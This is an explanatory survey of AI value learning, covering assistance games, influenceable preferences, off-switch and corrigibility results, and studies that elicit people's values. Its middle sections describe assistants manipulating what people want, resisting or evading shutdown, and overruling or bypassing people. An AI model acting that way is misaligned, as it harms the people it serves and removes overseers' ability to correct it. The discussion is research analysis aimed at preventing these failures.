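Asking is often easier than waiting for a demonstration, and it matters most when a value could be very strong. Suppose the assistant is 95 percent sure that Mara doesn't mind caged eggs, but thinks there is a 5 percent chance that buying them would betray her principles, with a value of −100. The expected value of buying them is then −5, so an assistant that didn't ask would pay 2 units extra for free-range eggs every week, probably for nothing. Asking her once could save her that expense or confirm that it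 is worthwhile. Since people don't always act on the values they state, the assistant should still pay attention to how she reacts to the bill.

The participants in the Minecraft study could see the finished house as a transparent outline over the game, so they always knew what they were trying to teach. Mara can't see her values this clearly, but cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she knows θ from the start.

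## What the cooperative game assumes about the person

Many people have not decided how much hens should count. Suppose Mara began to worry about hens a month ago, after reading one article. She says she would pay 2 units extra, but on another day she might have said 3 or nothing. The game assumes that she knows how much weight she gives to hens, so the assistant treats her current opinion as the judgment she would reach after thinking it through.

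In an invented example, Mara would be equally likely to settle on a weight of 0 or 4 if she thought about the question properly. Until then she acts on the average, which is 2. Free-range eggs cost 3 units more this year, so she buys the cheap ones, and an assistant that treats 2 as her settled weight will keep ordering them. If she made up her mind, she would have a 50% chance of settling on 4 and gaining 4 − 3 = 1 unit per order by switching to free-range. Otherwise she would keep buying the cheap ones. Helping her think is therefore worth half a unit per order on average, but the assistant has no reason to help unless its model allows for her being undecided.

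*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person who is also learning. The person chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, like slot machines, and learns what each is worth by trying it. The assistant sees which options the person tries but not the payoffs. The paper works out when an assistant can help such a person, and finds that people who choose better alone do not always do better with an assistant, because the result also depends on how much their choices reveal about the payoffs. For example, someone who repeats a choice after a good result and switches after a bad one shows the assistant whether each result was good or bad.

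This model fits tastes better than moral views. Mara can tell whether she likes a new coffee by drinking it, but she can't tell whether she should have bought eggs from caged hens by eating them. She may feel guilty, but guilt often fades with repetition, and an assistant that treated her feelings as payoffs would conclude she had learned that hens don't matter. People also change their moral views through arguments, conversations and seeing things for themselves, which the slot-machine model leaves out.

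In the comments on Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a more ambitious repair, which he presents as his impression of Russell's view. People have preferences about how to settle moral questions, so an assistant could learn those and then deliberate in a way the person endorses. Mara would need to know whose advice she trusts and what kind of argument she would regard as a trick, but not how much hens matter. Wei Dai, another commenter, expected moral philosophy to be among the last activities to benefit from AI, because people find it hard even to recognize a correct answer. He also worried about people who are sure of their values but wrong. The repair still assumes that Mara knows how she wants to reflect. That is probably easier to know than the answer, though she may be undecided about it too.

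### An assistant that makes people easier to please

The game also assumes that θ never changes. Moral views do change, and *Constructive Alignment* collects evidence on how. Values differ between generations, and people often value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. If Mara is undecided, approving cheap eggs every week may lead her to care less about hens.

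One advantage of treating θ as fixed is that it addresses Armstrong's worry that an assistant would manipulate people into confirming whichever reward function was easiest to satisfy. Christiano and another researcher, Jessica Taylor, replied that an assistant has no reason to do this if it regards the person's values as settled before its first action. In Taylor's example, an assistant thinks there is a 40 percent chance that someone likes heroin. Heroin is worth 5 to them if they do and −5 if they don't, so giving it to them has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1. The assistant also expects that someone who dislikes heroin would probably still say so after taking it, so it gains nothing by giving them the drug to get a more convenient answer.

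Heroin does change what a person wants. The assistant avoids temptation only because it wrongly assumes otherwise. The same error means that if the person becomes addicted in some other way, the assistant will take their pleas for heroin as evidence of what they wanted all along. Likewise, an assistant that accidentally talked Mara out of her concern would conclude that she had never cared much.

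Ananthakrishnan and colleagues partly relax the assumption. They let θ change, but the changes are fixed before play begins, so the assistant cannot affect them. They prove that without this restriction there are fundamental limits on how well an assistant can learn to help.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, entirely drop the assumption that θ is fixed. In their model, θ is part of the changing situation, and each of the assistant's actions affects both what happens next and what the person will want next. In their example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant was rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables, so it soothes her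 and orders the burgers. Alice ends up content, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the original request.

In the other main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so the first one his assistant shows him scores −100. But it turns him into a believer, so each one after that scores +100. Converting him gives the assistant a total of zero over two steps and a positive total over three or more.

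Mara's case shows how arbitrary such incentives can be. So far the value of cheap eggs has been set at 0 for every possible Mara. This was harmless while her weight stayed fixed, because adding a constant to all her rewards changes none of her choices. Another equally good scale starts from 0 for eggs that harm no hens and cost nothing extra, then subtracts her weight for harm and the price for expense. With free-range eggs at 2 units extra, the scales compare as follows:

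| Mara's weight on the hens | What the assistant orders | Score if cheap eggs always count as 0 | Score if harmless eggs at no extra cost count as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Free-range eggs | +2 | −2 |
| 0 | Cheap eggs | 0 | 0 |

An assistant that maximizes Mara's satisfaction week by week would try to make her care more about hens if it measured her satisfaction on one scale, and stop caring if it used the other. Her purchases cannot show which scale is right.

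### Eight ways to score a changing person

Once θ can change, designers have to say which version of the person judges the assistant's conduct. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find fault with all of them:

| What the assistant aims for | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Real-time reward: the person judges each moment as they are at that moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
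| Final reward: the person at the end judges everything | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward: the person at the start judges everything | Tends to lock in the views they started with |
| Natural shifts: the judge is the person as they would have become without the assistant | Gives up on helping them become wiser than that |
| Constrained real-time reward: real-time reward, but the person must develop as they would have without the assistant | May leave the assistant little it can do |
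| Myopic reward: only the next step counts | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward: one version of the person's values counts as correct | Somebody has to choose that version |
| ParetoUD: the assistant does only what every version of the person would find at least as good as inaction | Often allows nothing except inaction |

An assistant that serves ethically informed preferences has a privileged reward, and Carroll and colleagues put Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition in the same category. Choosing the right preferences to judge by does not remove the difficulty. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it will not make him happy. His assistant encourages him, and he becomes a poet and hates it. If the assistant judges by his original ambition, it should keep encouraging him for the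 rest of his life.

The examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the assistant knows every possible θ and how each action would change it. They reasonably answer that this strengthens their conclusion, since the problem remains even with perfect knowledge. They also point out that the influence can look welcome if the same numbers are given a different story. Bob's numbers could describe a boy who hates his first piano lessons and then loves playing. The same mathematics can describe a good teacher or a manipulator, so an assistant needs a further normative assumption about which changes are legitimate.

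### Putting limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, tries to supply such assumptions. They argue that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and that in practice ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. Their assistant still tries to make the person's life go well, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints. It should not set the person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values against one another. The person should endorse the outcome when looking back. The assistant should not shift the person's preferences too far or too fast, and it should not make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

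Alice's assistant would pass the test of looking back, since she ends up content. The other constraints have to catch it. If it soothed her with false claims about burgers, it made her beliefs less accurate. If it used only true but one-sided remarks, everything depends on the limit on influence. Kanwal and Tran define this by comparing the person's expected preferences with the assistant to those under a baseline, such as having no assistant. If Δ(*t*) is the distance between the two at time *t*, the assistant must satisfy

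Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step

where *B* is a total budget and δ is a limit at any one time. This has an odd consequence. Suppose the assistant tells Mara the truth about the cages, and her weight on the hens rises by 1 for good. The gap is then 1 in every later week, so a budget of 20 runs out after twenty weeks even if the assistant never mentions hens again. The limit δ does not control speed either, although Kanwal and Tran intend it to, because it caps the size of the gap and not how quickly the gap opens.

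Designers could avoid the first problem with a baseline in which someone honest tells Mara about the cages anyway. Kanwal and Tran allow for this, suggesting a human tutor as the baseline for education. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for people whose existing path involves addiction or discrimination. But choosing the baseline settles much of the moral question. They present the proposal as a sketch and leave open the baseline, the size of the limits and how to measure preferences. It is a useful list of what to watch for, but engineers could not build a system from it yet.

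### A reason to leave the switch alone

If an assistant may misjudge or change what someone values, that person needs to be able to stop it. But a machine with almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off because, as Russell likes to say, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that uncertainty about the person's preferences can give the machine a reason to let them switch it off.

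In their game, an assistant considering an action can take it without asking, switch itself off, or propose it and let the person either allow it or switch the assistant off. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a farm offers Mara a year of free-range eggs if she pays in advance. The assistant thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the deal is worth +10 to her, and a 0.4 probability that she will need the money for something else, making the deal worth −20.

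| What the assistant does | Expected value to Mara |
|---|---|
| Signs her up without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Drops the idea | 0 |
| Lets a faultless Mara decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

If Mara never makes mistakes, she accepts the deal when it is good and refuses it when it is bad, so the assistant can learn from her decision whether the deal is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the assistant is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

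Real people make mistakes. If Mara gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, she accepts a good deal with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

This is better than dropping the idea of the farm only while the error rate *e* is below 6/14, or about 0.43. Above that, the assistant does best by dropping the idea. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler's judgment is poor, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

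Designers also cannot make an assistant safe just by making it very unsure. The researchers found that when an assistant was more uncertain than the evidence justified, it deferred more but did less good, and that the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

The result depends on several other conditions, which *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) changes one at a time. ("Corrigible" means willing to let people correct it or switch it off.) Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, the assistant proposes an action worth −1, and the person tells it to shut down. The assistant can infer that the action was bad, but another action might be good and 99 rounds remain, so it stays on and proposes that one next. Adding a third reply, "wait", fixes this, because a person who says "shut down" when they could have said "wait" has shown that they don't want the other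 actions either. Since questions take up people's time, Freedman and Gleave think an assistant that asks only when it is really unsure may be more desirable than a strictly corrigible one.

Deference can also fail when each side knows something the other doesn't, as Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show. Someone wants to delete some files. Only they know whether their computer runs an old or a new system, and only the assistant knows which system its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

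| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should say yes only on the new system, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which gives an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even a perfectly rational person gets the best results from an assistant that sometimes bypasses them. This reason for bypassing the person disappears if the assistant can tell them everything it knows. Mara's assistant may know far more about farms than she does, so explaining what it knows before asking for her decision also helps keep her in charge.

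Moral values add another difficulty, because an assistant has less reason to obey people when it holds them to a higher standard. An assistant that serves Mara's ethically informed preferences counts it as a mistake when she goes against her own considered judgment. If she usually gives in and buys the cheap carton, her error rate is very high, and overruling her is then mathematically the better choice. An assistant that served only her wishes of the moment would not have this reason to overrule her.

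### When the assistant is sure, or its list is wrong

The reason to defer also weakens as the assistant learns. Here is the farm's offer again, with a growing probability that it is good for Mara:

| Probability that the deal is good | Value of signing without asking | Value if a faultless Mara decides | Deferring is best while her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
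| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

An assistant that is completely certain of θ defers only to someone who never makes mistakes. This may do little harm if the assistant is right, but it is a problem if the assistant is wrong, which can happen when the true θ is not among the candidates it considers.

There is no list of possible moral values like the list of possible houses in the Minecraft experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues. Suppose Mara will not buy eggs from caged hens at any price, but her assistant considers only weights from 0 to 10. As she refuses them at one price after another, the assistant becomes sure that her weight is 10. Then a shortage pushes the premium for cage-free eggs to 15, and the assistant orders caged eggs. When she objects, it treats her objection as a mistake, since nobody with a weight of 10 should pay 15. More evidence cannot correct the assistant,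 because under Bayes' rule a weight that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much harm an error of this kind can do. In the paper's example game, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a safe action is worth 1. In one case out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign. The faulty assistant then calculates that the risky action is worth at least 2, so it takes that action whatever anyone tells it. In 5 percent of all games, the assistant is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. These losses lower the game's expected value by 2.5, although the most anyone can gain is 2. An off switch does not help, because the faulty assistant has no incentive to obey it.

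If the programmers instead hard-wire the assistant to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and shut the assistant down if it disobeys. In nine cases out of ten they gain 1, and in the other they lose nothing, so the expected value is 0.9. But if the faulty assistant can find a way to avoid situations where the switch works, it will do so. Rewarding the assistant for shutting down doesn't solve this either, because it may then shut itself down when nothing is wrong. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify. Adam Gleave, who advised on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, replies in its comments that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. He is right, but people most need an off switch when something else has already gone wrong.

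Yudkowsky and his colleagues object that uncertainty does not make an assistant corrigible even before it has finished learning. In their argument, known as the problem of fully updated deference, an uncertain assistant can also refuse to shut down, keep studying people until it has learned all it can, and then act on the result. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People hope the AI will defer to them because it is unsure of the colour. But once it has asked them and learned that they like red, it no longer needs them.

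Russell replies in the same article that an assistant could become certain of something so absurd only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. He adds that if its final estimate were only slightly wrong, so that people got 99.9 percent of what they could have had, they would probably still do far better than they would on their own. He also argues that staying on to observe is itself an action that might do harm, so an uncertain assistant should ask permission for that too.

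Yudkowsky answers that the assistant will stop asking when it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain, and that it can foresee this and protect itself in advance. He also expects any learning rule people can now write down to end up far from their true values. As Astral Codex Ten observes, the central disagreement is whether the assistant could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

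It could for moral values. Observation alone cannot separate a person's aims from their mistakes. That requires normative assumptions, which designers may get wrong. So Yudkowsky is right that uncertainty does not protect against a bad method of learning values. Russell's replies show that uncertainty is still valuable while the assistant is learning, if the method is roughly sound and the list of candidates is broad. An assistant that kept some probability for "none of these" would at least have a reason to listen when Mara objected to the caged eggs.

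Designers can also build deference in directly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no single reward function can make an agent meet all five standard requirements for corrigibility across a whole class of situations that includes chances to shut down and to tamper with its own reward. Nayebi therefore gives the assistant five separate goals in strict order: deferring to people, keeping the off switch within their reach, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects, and only then doing its task. No gain on the task can outweigh a loss on the goals above it. He proves that such an assistant is corrigible in the off-switch game, even when each side has private information.

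This protects Mara from an assistant that is confident but wrong, as long as its designers have specified the higher goals correctly. The drawback is that the assistant would also obey her on evenings when she is tired and tells it to cancel the eggs she thinks she ought to buy.

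## Learning values from questions and conversation

When Mara cancels the free-range eggs one evening when she is tired, the assistant can't tell from the order whether she is short of money, has changed her mind about the hens, or is acting against her own judgment. It can find out by asking her.

Conversation also gives evidence about feelings and about cases that have never come up. If Mara is annoyed after unpacking a cheap carton of eggs, the reason may be her own choice or the two broken eggs, and she can say which. She can also say what she thinks about the eggs in restaurant cakes before the assistant has to book a restaurant.

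A single answer can reduce uncertainty that years of receipts leave unresolved. If Mara is as likely as not to be misled about how the hens live, the probability that she cares can't fall below 33 percent, however many cheap cartons she buys. Suppose the assistant then asks whether she would pay 2 units extra if she knew that the cheap eggs came from caged hens. If 90 percent of people who care would say yes, and 10 percent of people who don't, a yes raises the probability that she cares from 33 to 82 percent.

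Like all behaviour, an answer is evidence only under a normative assumption, in this case that people mostly mean what they say.

### A profile from 57 questions

A questionnaire is the most orderly way to ask people about their values. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* uses one based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values, which include achievement, tradition and care for nature. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. The questionnaire has 57 items, three for each value. Each item describes a person, such as someone who thinks it is important to care for nature, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them from 1 to 6.

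The researchers average each respondent's ratings for each value and then subtract that person's overall average, because some people give high ratings to everything. A 5 for nature means little from someone who also gives 5 to wealth, tradition and achievement. After the subtraction, a positive score means the person rated that value above their own average.

Most of a profile has no bearing on any one question, so the method selects two values for each query. A language model first rates how relevant each of the 19 values is to the query, giving it 0, 0.5 or 1. The method multiplies this rating by the person's score and takes the two highest results. Suppose Mara asks whether she should accept a better-paid job with a company that keeps caged hens. With invented scores, the calculation might look like this:

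| Value | Mara's score | Relevance to the job offer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for people close to her | +1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Care for nature | +1.5 | 1 | +1.5 |
| Personal security | +0.6 | 1 | +0.6 |
| Achievement | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Wealth | −0.8 | 1 | −0.8 |

The assistant would base its advice on care for nature and personal security. It would also play down wealth and achievement, which are relevant but matter less to her than most things. It would leave out her strongest value because the question doesn't involve it. The researchers stopped at two values because steering a model towards more tended to weaken the effect of each and make the answers less coherent.

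To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 1,501 scenarios in which someone asks for advice and two values conflict, with a defensible case on each side. From 959 people in a nationally representative American sample, they chose 152 whose profiles differed as much as possible. A small language model then wrote advice for these people under several conditions. Another model rated how strongly each piece of advice expressed each value, and the researchers scored how well the resulting ranking matched the person's own, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

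| What shaped the advice | Match with the person's ranking | Logical quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| The full value profile, in the instructions | 0.29 | 3.6 |
| The selected values, in the instructions | 0.37 | 3.8 |
| The same, plus changes to the model's internal activity | 0.48 | 3.2 |
| The same, plus a small trained add-on for each value | 0.52 | 3.4 |

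Demographic facts did not help here, and two well-chosen values worked better than all 19. But the effect was much smaller when 51 people rated the advice. They gave the selected values an average of 4.62 out of 6 in advice written with those values in the instructions, compared with 4.44 in ordinary advice. The researchers did not have people rate advice from the two strongest methods. They also did not test whether people found the advice more useful, since they were only trying to make it reflect the profile.

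The relevance rating is the weakest step for an assistant like Mara's, because it is the same for everyone and the method leaves routine requests alone. A model would probably treat "the usual order, please" as routine, even though it raises a moral question for Mara. Schwartz's list also has no separate entry for animal welfare, so her concern for hens has to count as care for nature.

### Reflecting before answering

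A questionnaire relies on people already knowing what they think. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) built a system that helps people work out their views first. In the main study, 21 people taught the system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour. They watched short clips of a simple computer game in which four characters each own an orchard, and one of them moves around picking apples and collecting rubbish, sometimes on its neighbours' land.

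The system first picks a few clips that differ as much as possible, and the person explains in one to three sentences whether the character acted respectfully in each. A language model then guesses what the person bases these judgments on and suggests other things to consider. For example, it might say that staying in one's own orchard seems to matter most to them, and ask whether stealing apples or helping with the rubbish matters too. The person can correct the guess and go back over the clips. Next, the system asks about the clip it is least sure how to classify. Finally, the language model uses the whole conversation to act as a personal reward model, giving new clips a 1 if it predicts the person would call them respectful and a 0 if not.

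The conversation took 16 minutes on average. Each participant then labelled 50 clips to test the system's predictions. The system scored 68 percent on a measure where guessing gives 50. A version that had only the first round of explanations scored 59 percent, as did a small neural network trained on 30 of the person's own labels. A network trained on everyone's labels together scored 48 percent, no better than guessing, because people meant such different things by respect. They mentioned 12 considerations, and only one pair of participants used the same set.

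Some of those considerations depended on the order of events, such as whether the character cleared its own rubbish before picking apples, or whether a neighbour had trespassed first. Arnold and colleagues pointed out that a reward function based only on the present situation can't represent such considerations. The language model could take them into account because it read each clip from beginning to end.

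The second study had only nine participants, who judged what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. Conversation again improved the system's accuracy, from 53 to 65 percent. But a neural network trained on 30 labels from the same person reached 79 percent, and one trained on everyone's labels reached 77 percent. Participants agreed with each other more than in the first study, so pooling their labels did little harm. Conversation therefore seems most useful when people differ a lot and have little time to label examples.

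Blair and colleagues credit the improvement to reflection. But the comparison version had less information of every kind, so the gain may come partly from the extra conversation. The researchers also did not use the personal reward models to train a character, so it is unclear how a character trained this way would behave.

In interviews, many participants said their idea of respect had changed during the session, partly because of the system's suggestions. If Mara's assistant asks whether she has thought about what happens to male chicks, the question may help her notice something she already cares about or give her a new concern, and her answers alone won't show which.

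### Telling a value from a style

Most assistants will learn people's values from ordinary use, without a questionnaire or a guided conversation. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models infer the value behind someone's choices or a superficial feature that happens to go with it. In the paper's example, a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment, and these doctors all happen to practice family medicine. An assistant that inferred a preference for family medicine would recommend family doctors even if they didn't explain treatments.

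The test gives a model 5, 20 or 40 past choices that an imaginary user made between two AI tools. In these choices, a value and a style always go together. For example, the user might always prefer a formal tool that avoids harm to an informal one that is fair. The test then swaps the styles and asks the model whether the user would choose an informal tool that avoids harm or a formal one that is fair. Its answer shows whether its prediction follows the value or the style. The benchmark uses 11 values, six of which are moral duties described by the philosopher W. D. Ross and five of which come from Schwartz.

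Across nine models, predictions followed the value only 30 percent of the time, and every model scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Explicitly telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the figure to 33 percent. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 percent, apparently because their reasoning often focused on the superficial features.

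Ashkinaze and colleagues call this a worst case because a value and a style rarely coincide perfectly in real life. Every past choice in their records fits both explanations equally well, so under Bayes' rule neither 5 choices nor 40 would change the odds between them. This may be why longer records made almost no difference. It is not a logical error for a model to start from the assumption that people are more consistent about style than about values.

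One choice that distinguishes between the two motives would help far more. Suppose Mara's free-range eggs have always come in brown cartons, and the assistant thinks it equally likely that she cares about the hens or the colour. Suppose also that 88 percent of the time she chooses the eggs that match what she cares about. If she then picks free-range eggs in a white carton over caged eggs in a brown one, the probability that she cares about the hens rises from 50 to 88 percent. An assistant could also get this evidence by asking her.

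The models' poor result with explicit instructions is harder to explain, since those instructions stated the task. The models did well in a separate test that stated which values the options expressed, so they seem to have had trouble recognizing the value behind a series of choices. If so, a person can help a great deal by naming the value. None of the researchers' checks with people repeated the models' task, so it is unclear how often a human observer would have followed the value. The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

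### Predicting one opinion from others

If a person's values form a pattern, an assistant should be able to use some of their opinions to predict the rest. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tested this with the World Values Survey, which asks people in more than 70 countries about religion, politics, morality and trust. They turned people's answers into plain statements, such as "I don't believe in life after death." For each of 800 people, they gave language models up to 200 of that person's statements and asked the models to predict the person's answers to 39 other questions.

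The models were right 55 to 65 percent of the time. Simpler methods put that in perspective:

| How the prediction was made | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45% |
| GPT-4o, told nothing about the person | 55% |
| GPT-4o, told only demographic facts | 60% |
| GPT-4o, given 200 of the person's statements | 63% |
| The most common answer among all respondents | 65% |
| The most common answer among the people who agree with this person most | 74% |

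GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, learned something from the 200 statements, but it would have done slightly better by ignoring them and always giving the most common answer worldwide. Looking up people with similar opinions worked much better. A small language model that Jiang and colleagues trained on the survey also reached about 74 percent. As in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, a small network trained for the task learned more from individual answers than general language models did.

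The 200 statements raised GPT-4o's accuracy on ethical values and norms from 66 to 78 percent, so moral opinions were more predictable than most. The statements made no difference on economic questions.

Looking up similar people has two drawbacks for a personal assistant. It can't answer a question that none of those people have been asked. It also attributes their opinions to Mara, so it will tend to be wrong where she disagrees with them, which may be on the matters she has thought about most.

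### A portrait drawn from a month of chat

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, let people judge how well an AI had understood them. Twenty people in their twenties exchanged messages with a chatbot called Day for about a month, on subjects from chicken recipes to exam stress. Day's instructions were to be a curious friend, with no mention of values. Participants also filled in the 57-item questionnaire. A language model then read each person's messages and answered the same questionnaire on their behalf.

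The two sets of answers correlated moderately, at about 0.58. The model gave the same rating as the person 30 percent of the time and came within one point 64 percent of the time. Some of this agreement may come from what most people have in common, since guessing the average person's answers can work quite well, as it did in the World Values Survey. When participants saw both profiles as unlabelled charts, 15 of the 20 chose the one based on their own answers as the better picture of them, and five chose the model's.

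In another test, the AI imitated each participant while answering questions such as what the rich owe to society. Participants rated how much each answer sounded like them, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Answers based on their chats averaged 77, and answers based on their questionnaire averaged 73. Answers based on random values averaged 51, and answers designed to express the opposite of their views averaged 35. The nineteen numbers from the questionnaire therefore worked nearly as well as a month of chats, although a high rating could also mean that an answer matched the participant's tone but not their opinion.

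The model's most worrying mistakes came from assuming that people didn't care about topics they hadn't discussed. One participant had rated the importance of his country's security at 5 out of 6. He had never discussed it with Day, so the model gave it a 2, with the explanation that he didn't think about it. After reading this, he began to agree. He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up his own opinion because the explanation was fluent.

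Another participant had rated care for nature 5 out of 6, and the model rated it 2. She thought the lower score was fair because she cared about nature but did little for it. An assistant needs to record both how much she cares and how much she acts, since simply replacing her 5 with a 2 would lose the difference.

*Value Faces* (2026), which examines how people present themselves differently in different relationships, handles silence about a value better. A language model rates ten values separately for each of a person's conversations, and records "no data" when a conversation gives no evidence about one. It also estimates how informative each conversation is, so that a long talk about a career change can count for more than an exchange about train times. Keeping conversations separate also matters for Mara, who may talk about hens with her vegetarian friends but never at work.

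### Answers that change from week to week

People may answer even a direct question differently a week later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as the years of life they would gain, how long they had waited and whether anyone depended on them. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the repeated questions harder to recognize.

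When nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, individuals gave their usual answer about 99 percent of the time. On controversial cases, they departed from it about 10 to 18 percent of the time. Only five of the 52 people analyzed in the larger study answered all six repeated questions the same way every time.

Haste does not seem to explain the inconsistency, since people took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice. They also changed their minds more often when the two patients were nearly equal by their own standards. Noisy rationality likewise predicts more inconsistency in close calls. With β = 1, someone who departs from their usual answer 14 percent of the time behaves as if the better option were worth only about 1.8 units more to them. This is awkward for an assistant because the close calls, where answers are least consistent, also reveal the most about how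 someone weighs one consideration against another.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers from each session. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 80 percent of all possible pairs of patients, only slightly more than the 73 percent for models of two different people. Fitting errors account for part of the disagreement, since answers generated by a fixed rule produced models that agreed only 89 percent of the time.

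The simplest remedy is to ask more than once, though this helps only if the person's view stays the same. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) recommends repeating questions over time to separate deeply held views from passing judgments. If Mara gives her usual answer 86 percent of the time and her lapses are independent, at least two of three answers will be her usual one about 95 percent of the time.

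Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for real changes of mind in a larger study of kidney allocation, in which 404 people completed three to five sessions. People changed their answers to repeated questions 6 to 20 percent of the time. Some came to rely more on the one or two factors they considered most important. Others kept weighing many factors, but the weights changed noticeably between sessions. A model trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group, and it generally became less accurate over time.

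The choices don't show why people changed. Someone who starts to consider only the years of life a patient would gain may have worked out what matters, or may be tired of reading eight facts about each patient. An assistant should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second. Keswani and colleagues see this as a basic limit of learning from choices alone and recommend asking people for their reasons. If Mara tells her assistant in March that hens matter a great deal and in May that they don't, it should ask what changed before averaging the two answers.

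The patients in these studies were hypothetical, the participants had nothing at stake, and the studies lasted only days or weeks. Doctors' views might be steadier, and people's views could change more over several years.

### Wording and flattery

As with the moral dilemmas, how a question is asked affects the answer. In the chat study by Yun and colleagues, one participant found that she had misread several questionnaire items about leadership that the AI had interpreted correctly. Another said that she tended to pick answers in the middle of the scale, as she believed other Koreans did. Her profile would look flatter than that of someone who cared equally strongly about the same things but used the whole scale.

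The assistant's reactions can also influence a person's answers. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people's decisions about kidneys varied with the kind and source of the feedback they received. If Mara's assistant replies "That's a thoughtful choice" whenever she favours the hens, it may be teaching her to give that answer.

People also like to give answers that make them look good, even to themselves. Participants in the chat study had instructions to describe themselves in the questionnaire as they were, not as they would like to be, but one participant still thought that people answer such questions in a way that makes them feel better.

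The earlier calculation shows how much flattering answers cost. It assumed that only 10 percent of people who don't care about hens would say that they would pay extra. Suppose instead that 40 percent would, because it sounds kinder:

| Mara's answer | Probability that she cares if 10% of indifferent people say yes | Probability that she cares if 40% of indifferent people say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Before she answers | 33% | 33% |
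| Yes | 82% | 53% |
| No | 5% | 8% |

The wish to look good makes a yes much less informative but hardly affects a no, since few people pretend to care less than they do. If Mara's friends make fun of vegetarians, though, she might feel pressure to understate how much she cares, so the assistant has to consider which answer would make her look good to the people around her.

The assistant can also ask more specific questions. Nearly everyone would say yes to "Do you care about animal suffering?" It is harder for Mara to say yes just to look good when the question is "Shall I switch you to free-range from Monday, for about £50 more a year?", because she knows she will have to pay. But a no may only mean that £50 is too much this year, so the assistant could then ask what she would want if the price were the same.

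### Consent to a value profile

A record of what someone believes is right, and of where they fall short of it, is more sensitive than a record of what they buy. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* treats informed consent that people can withdraw as a precondition for using such profiles responsibly, whether a questionnaire collects them or a system infers them from behaviour. The researchers withheld the raw profiles because the people who supplied them had not agreed to publication.

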